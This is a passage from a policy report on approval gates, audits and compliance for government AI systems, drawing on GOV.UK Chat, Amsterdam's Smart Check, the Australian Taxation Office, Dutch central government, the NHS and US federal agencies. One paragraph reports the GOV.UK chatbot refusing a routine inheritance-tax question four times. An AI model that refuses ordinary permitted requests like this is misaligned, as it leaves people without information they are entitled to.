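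At 90% accuracy, up to 1,500 of the first 15,000 answers would have been wrong or incomplete. Such answers are often partly correct, but a missing condition can be as harmful as a false statement. In May the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who can't afford tax advice, tried the system on common tax questions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But another of Chat's answers was that no capital gains tax would arise on a house given to a sister, which can be false.

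Another question was from an imaginary pensioner with a £33,000 pension, who asked whether to pay back a winter heating payment. Chat began with a clear "No", which is right only if the person's total income stays below £35,000. The answer mentioned this threshold further down, so someone who read only the first line could get an unexpected bill. LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, but noted that it had tested far fewer questions than GDS.

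The system can also be too cautious. Flanagan, who writes for the consumer magazine Which?, asked how to reduce inheritance tax and got three refusals, then another after rephrasing the question. This was partly deliberate, because GDS designed Chat not to give advice. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* retells a test with the opposite fault, in which Chat left out a threshold that could have changed its answer and didn't ask for the information needed to apply that threshold. These few examples were chosen because they were interesting, so they can't give an error rate, but they do show which kinds of question GDS should test in larger numbers.

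### What the two cases can and cannot show

Smart Check is good evidence that a model can pass its tests on old cases and fail on new ones. It also shows that a public body can stop a project after years of work. The team never got its extra year, so the case doesn't show that a fair welfare model is impossible. Nor does it show that applicants are better off with the caseworkers. The evidence also has gaps. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran Lighthouse Reports' tests themselves and returned only totals. They also couldn't fully reproduce some of their own earlier results.

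GOV.UK Chat shows that trials can lead to specific improvements, such as the clarifying questions. It is weaker evidence about gates, because every trial led to the next one and outsiders don't know what result would have stopped the project. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that "independent evaluation" was part of the process, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but most of the published figures come from the team that built the system. Amsterdam's project is easier to judge because the city let journalists examine its failure in detail, but it was not necessarily run worse.

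The difference in outcome also reflects what the systems do. People who need welfare couldn't opt out of Smart Check, and a mistake could lead to them being investigated. People choose to use Chat and can check its sources. GDS could reasonably release a system that is wrong one time in ten if users know this and look at the links, but that error rate would not be reasonable for Amsterdam in deciding whom to investigate. The benefits office's sorter is closer to Smart Check in this respect, since the people who write in don't choose to have a machine rank their letters.

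The official public records of both projects became outdated. The Dutch register correctly lists Smart Check as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, nearly two years after the city stopped the pilot, the entry still included the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff. In June 2026, a month after the official launch, the British record still described a four-week test for up to 2,000 people, after which GDS would remove their access.

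## What audits and studies show about compliance and effect

Outsiders can follow Smart Check and GOV.UK Chat closely because their owners published so much about them. Auditors and researchers have checked many more systems in less detail, mostly to find out whether teams carry out the required steps. There is a fair amount of evidence on compliance, most of it discouraging. There is much less evidence on whether the steps make systems better, which compliance alone doesn't show.

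### Approvals without a pass mark

In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on how the Australian Taxation Office governs its AI. The tax office had 43 models of its own in production in May 2024, none of which made fully automated decisions. The auditors looked most closely at the 14 it had deployed since July 2023.

The tax office said that a model passes two decision points before it enters service. The head of the data science team makes a technical "go/no go" decision, and the part of the office that will use the model then accepts it. The evidence for the 14 models was thin, although the process as described resembles a gate.

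| Step | Models with evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Approval by the business area | 14 |
| Signed memo on the final test run | 12 |
| Completed data ethics assessment | 10 |
| Technical measures for monitoring the model in use | 1 |
| Performance benchmark to meet before deployment | 0 |
| Check for bias and fairness during development | 0 |
| Acceptance testing by users | 0 |
| Monitoring of the model's effect on the office's work | 0 |

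Every model had been approved, but nobody could show what standard a model had to meet for approval. The signed memos recorded that a model had run successfully from start to finish. At the benefits office, such a memo would show that the sorter had processed 1,000 letters without crashing, but not how many urgent ones it had found.

Similarly, the auditors found no evidence of approval for 15 of the 33 design documents for the 14 models, although staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 were "reviewed and accepted". The tax office said that staff may have recorded later updates elsewhere.

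Some of the zeros in the table may reflect poor filing, because a team can test a model and lose the record. All 14 models had also been in use for less than a year. Ten of them look for patterns in unlabelled data, and the tax office said technical measures for these were hard to develop. That difficulty doesn't explain why nobody tracked whether the models saved time or brought in revenue.

The audit's best-known figure, that 74% of the 43 models had no completed data ethics assessment, overstates non-compliance because the requirement covered only models that were new or significantly changed after January 2022. The tax office counted 24 such models, of which 14 (58%) lacked an assessment. The auditors thought the office was interpreting "significantly changed" too narrowly, so more models may have needed one.

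Compliance also seems to have improved. Ten of the 14 latest models had an assessment, which implies that none of the eight introduced earlier under the same rule had one. But only two assessments covered all ten, so much of the improvement may come from one team completing a single assessment.

The auditors concluded that the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements were "partly effective" and found no clearly defined process for approving models. They made seven recommendations, and the tax office agreed to all of them in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on governance of AI* (2025). It planned to have an AI policy by December 2025 and a common way to monitor its models by December 2026.

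It is unclear how much of this the tax office has done. It updated its *ATO AI transparency statement* in February 2026, but that is the office's own account. The Australian National Audit Office's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* refers back to the AI audit and describes a further audit that the auditors "could" carry out.

The 2025 audit cost about A$893,000 and mainly examined governance and records. The Auditor-General wrote that the audit office was still developing the ability to test in more depth how AI tools work. The audit therefore found that the tax office couldn't demonstrate that its models were sound, but it didn't determine how many were unsound.

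### Missing assessments in Dutch government and English hospitals

Figures from other countries suggest that the tax office is not unusual. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems for its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and most of the rest had ended.

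The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) reports that, of the 287 AI systems government organisations were using or trying out, 132 had a risk assessment, 81 had none, and for 74 the organisation didn't know. The English summary combines the last two groups when it says that the organisations have not weighed the risks of more than half their systems. The organisations also didn't know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand.

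The Dutch figures combine live systems with experiments, and some teams said it was too early to assess an experiment whose data and purpose were still undecided. That is a reasonable reason to wait with a prototype that reads old letters, but not with one that sets the order in which clerks read letters. The organisations had also not assessed a third of the systems that they themselves rated high-risk.

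The auditors did not check any of the answers the organisations gave in 2024. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* reports that for an earlier audit, in 2022, they themselves examined nine government algorithms, and only three met all the basic requirements. Nine is too few to estimate a rate for the whole government, but the result gives no reason to think that the organisations' 2024 answers were too pessimistic.

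When members of parliament asked about the missing assessments, the government replied that the EU's AI Act would soon require risk assessments for high-risk systems, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The EU has since postponed most of those duties.

In England, the law already requires a safety assessment for digital tools used in health care. The DCB0129 standard requires the manufacturer to assess the clinical risks of its product, and DCB0160 requires each hospital or other organisation to assess the product again in its own setting. This division makes sense for tools like the letter sorter, whose safety depends on the evening skim.

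For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 National Health Service (NHS) organisations in early 2025 to find out how many tools had these assessments. The 204 organisations that replied reported 14,747 deployments in total, with a product counted once for each organisation that used it.

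| Documented assurance | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both standards | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's assessment only | 8.7% |
| Local assessment only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. The study's headline figure of more than 10,000 unassured deployments is an extrapolation from the 5,982 reported by organisations that answered all the questions, on the assumption that the others are similar.

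These figures cover all kinds of digital tools, not just AI, and the organisations reported them without outside checks. The organisations also disagreed about what to count, with one hospital trust reporting three tools in total and another 1,115. Some old systems have run for years without obvious trouble, so the 70% without documents are not necessarily all unsafe. Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services, which gives them an interest in finding a problem. Even so, the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain.

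Oskrochi and colleagues did not judge the quality of the documents, and they describe safety cases that staff had copied from other organisations or never updated. The 17.3% therefore measures completed paperwork, and the share of tools that somebody has examined properly could be lower.

A follow-up study, which BMJ Group summarised in August 2026, looked for the causes. The organisations averaged one full-time-equivalent clinical safety officer each, and many officers had other duties. With about 83 deployments per organisation, that leaves less than three working days a year for each deployment. The researchers also found that staff misunderstood the standards and that nobody routinely enforces them.

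Full compliance is possible, since thirteen organisations reported it, including a trust with 50 tools. NHS England is reviewing both standards, as its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. Clearer wording would help with the misunderstandings but wouldn't give the safety officers more time.

### Rating a system out of the rules

A team can also avoid an assessment by giving its system a lower risk rating. The Dutch auditors pointed out that the AI Act creates an incentive to do this, because it places no further duties on systems rated minimal risk. Dutch organisations rated 155 of their 287 current systems as minimal risk and 30 as high risk. Those ratings may be correct, since most of the systems do internal work such as transcribing speech, but the auditors did not test them.

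In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring each high-impact system into compliance or stop using it.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what 28 agencies had done by the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in every required field for its 90 deployed high-impact systems and withdrawn four others from use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended anything that did not meet the requirements. But the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which together account for many of the government's law enforcement systems, had published no update.

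Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Department of Energy changed two deployed systems, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, from high-impact to not high-impact, and so no longer had to provide the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well be right, since an office assistant hardly seems high-impact, but they also removed the requirement just as the safeguards were due.

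The definition has become narrower. The Biden administration's rules covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the current ones cover systems that serve as its "principal basis". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 systems across the two years' lists and found that agencies had kept 175 sensitive systems in the stricter class and moved 32 out of it, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement. Agencies moved more than half of the 32 because the systems were not the principal basis for a decision.

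The letter sorter could escape in the same way, because it only ranks the letters and a caseworker still decides each claim.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact systems in the 2025 lists lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That number is easy to overstate, because it includes systems with only one blank field and the lists date from before the deadline. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuilt version of the government's file, gives a count for each safeguard. Of 445 high-impact systems, 45 had established testing before deployment and 16 had an established way to appeal. Agencies had left these fields blank for about 71% of the systems. Many of the 445 were not yet in use, and a blank field doesn't prove that nobody did the work. But where the appeal field is blank, people affected by the system can't tell from the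 file whether they can appeal.

### Whether the steps improve systems

None of these figures show that an assessed system works better than an unassessed one. Responsible Ai UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), which came out of a workshop with government, industry and researchers, reports a similar gap in the evidence on toolkits. An OECD catalogue lists about 1,000 tools for trustworthy AI, but Responsible Ai UK reports little evidence that any of them are widely used, limited evidence that they benefit a business, and a lack of evidence about which ones work and for whom.

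Responsible Ai UK funds such tools, so it has no obvious reason to play down their success. Its best example is a small trial at Kainos, a software company. For eight weeks, project managers there used a set of cards with questions about responsible innovation and answered a weekly survey. They liked the cards, which prompted them to ask whether AI was the right tool. Kainos thought the approach might not speed work up but could lead to better results overall. These are participants' views, and the trial did not measure the software they built.

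Australia's federal trial and the New South Wales review committee both led some teams to change their projects, but nobody measured whether the changed systems did less harm.

It would be hard to tell whether gates help by comparing projects that went through them with projects that didn't. Governments send their riskiest projects through the most gates, so gated projects could fail more often even if the gates help. Where gates are easy to skip, the comparison can instead make them look more effective than they are, because well-run teams are more likely to comply and their systems would probably do better anyway.

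A fair test would assign gates at random, or at least randomise the order in which departments adopt them. It would also need many projects. If 20% of projects without gates caused a serious problem in their first year and gates cut this to 10%, researchers would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an effect, whereas the Dutch organisations had 120 AI systems in use between them.

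Researchers would also have to choose the outcome carefully. Counts of reported incidents could mislead, because a hospital that takes safety seriously will look for faults and report more of them, so it could appear more dangerous than one that never looks. Complaints would be an equally poor guide at the benefits office. Having clerks reread a sample of letters in every office, with or without gates, would give a fairer comparison.

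Past disasters can't settle the question either. Oskrochi and colleagues list several, including a fault in a medical risk calculator that went unnoticed for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people. A safety case would have prevented the harm only if the assessors had found the fault, and the example doesn't show that they would have.

### Paperwork, delays and cover for bad systems

Critics of gates say that they mainly produce paperwork. Responsible Ai UK warns of "checkbox compliance" and of a side industry that lets organisations claim to be responsible without changing much. The tax office's experience gives this criticism some support. One group of its models, used to identify doubtful claims for work expenses, had no completed data ethics assessment until December 2024. This was more than three years after the first model went into use, so the assessment could have little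 effect. Yet one of these models appeared useful before the assessment was complete. In tests on past data, it had improved the selection of cases for audit by 19 percentage points over a simpler method.

Defenders can reply that usefulness to the tax office was never in doubt, and that an ethics assessment is about what happens to taxpayers. The tax office did examine why the model selected more men than women, and attributed this to men claiming larger amounts. A reviewer might have asked whether that explained the whole difference. The 14 recent models most often lacked a benchmark, which takes one line to write. Their approvals show that sign-off without a pass mark can't stop much. They aren't evidence against gates with a pass mark, because the tax office had none.

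A second complaint is that gates delay systems that would help people. One Dutch organisation told the auditors that developers spend a lot of time on accountability tasks instead of building AI, and that this can be "paralysing". Others said they couldn't tell when an assessment was good enough. Brookings lists a risk-averse culture, shortages of skilled staff, slow procurement and inflexible budgets among the causes of delay in American agencies, but doesn't measure how much of the delay comes from reviews.

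The compliance figures weaken this complaint. If 70% of NHS deployments have no documented assessment, the safety standards can't have delayed most of those tools for long. The minority who comply bear the burden, which is unfair to them and gives others a reason not to start complying. Shorter forms for low-risk systems, such as the 15-minute check in New South Wales, are a sensible answer, provided risk is rated honestly.

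Delaying a system like the sorter can do harm. Suppose a gate holds it up for three months, during which about 200 urgent letters arrive. If each waits three days in the ordinary queue, they wait 600 days in total. Now suppose the office instead launches at once with half the staff and no skim, so that a letter the sorter misses waits three weeks.

| | Urgent letters that wait | Days each waits | Total days |
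|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Immediate launch, sorter misses 20% | 40 | 21 | 840 |
| Immediate launch, sorter misses 5% | 10 | 21 | 210 |

The delay prevents harm if the sorter misses 20% and causes harm if it misses 5%. (Totals are a crude measure, since one family that waits three weeks may suffer more than seven that wait three days.) The office can't know which is true without a test, so the complaint supports testing quickly rather than skipping the test.

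The most serious criticism of gates is that they can protect a bad system by certifying it. The tax office's checklists, which listed unapproved documents as accepted, are a small example. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its published list showed that monitoring was still in development and an independent review was incomplete.

However, in both cases the written record also exposed the problem. Auditors could contradict the checklists because the unapproved documents were on file, and a journalist could check NASA's statement against its list. Amsterdam's written goals for Smart Check likewise made its failure hard to deny. Oskrochi and colleagues add that the rules can expose a careless organisation as well as protect it, because a patient harmed by an unassessed tool could cite the missing assessment as a sign of recklessness.

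This defence works only if people outside the project can see the record. Dutch organisations reported 433 systems in 2024, of which 22 were in the public algorithm register. Not every system has to be registered, but the cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).
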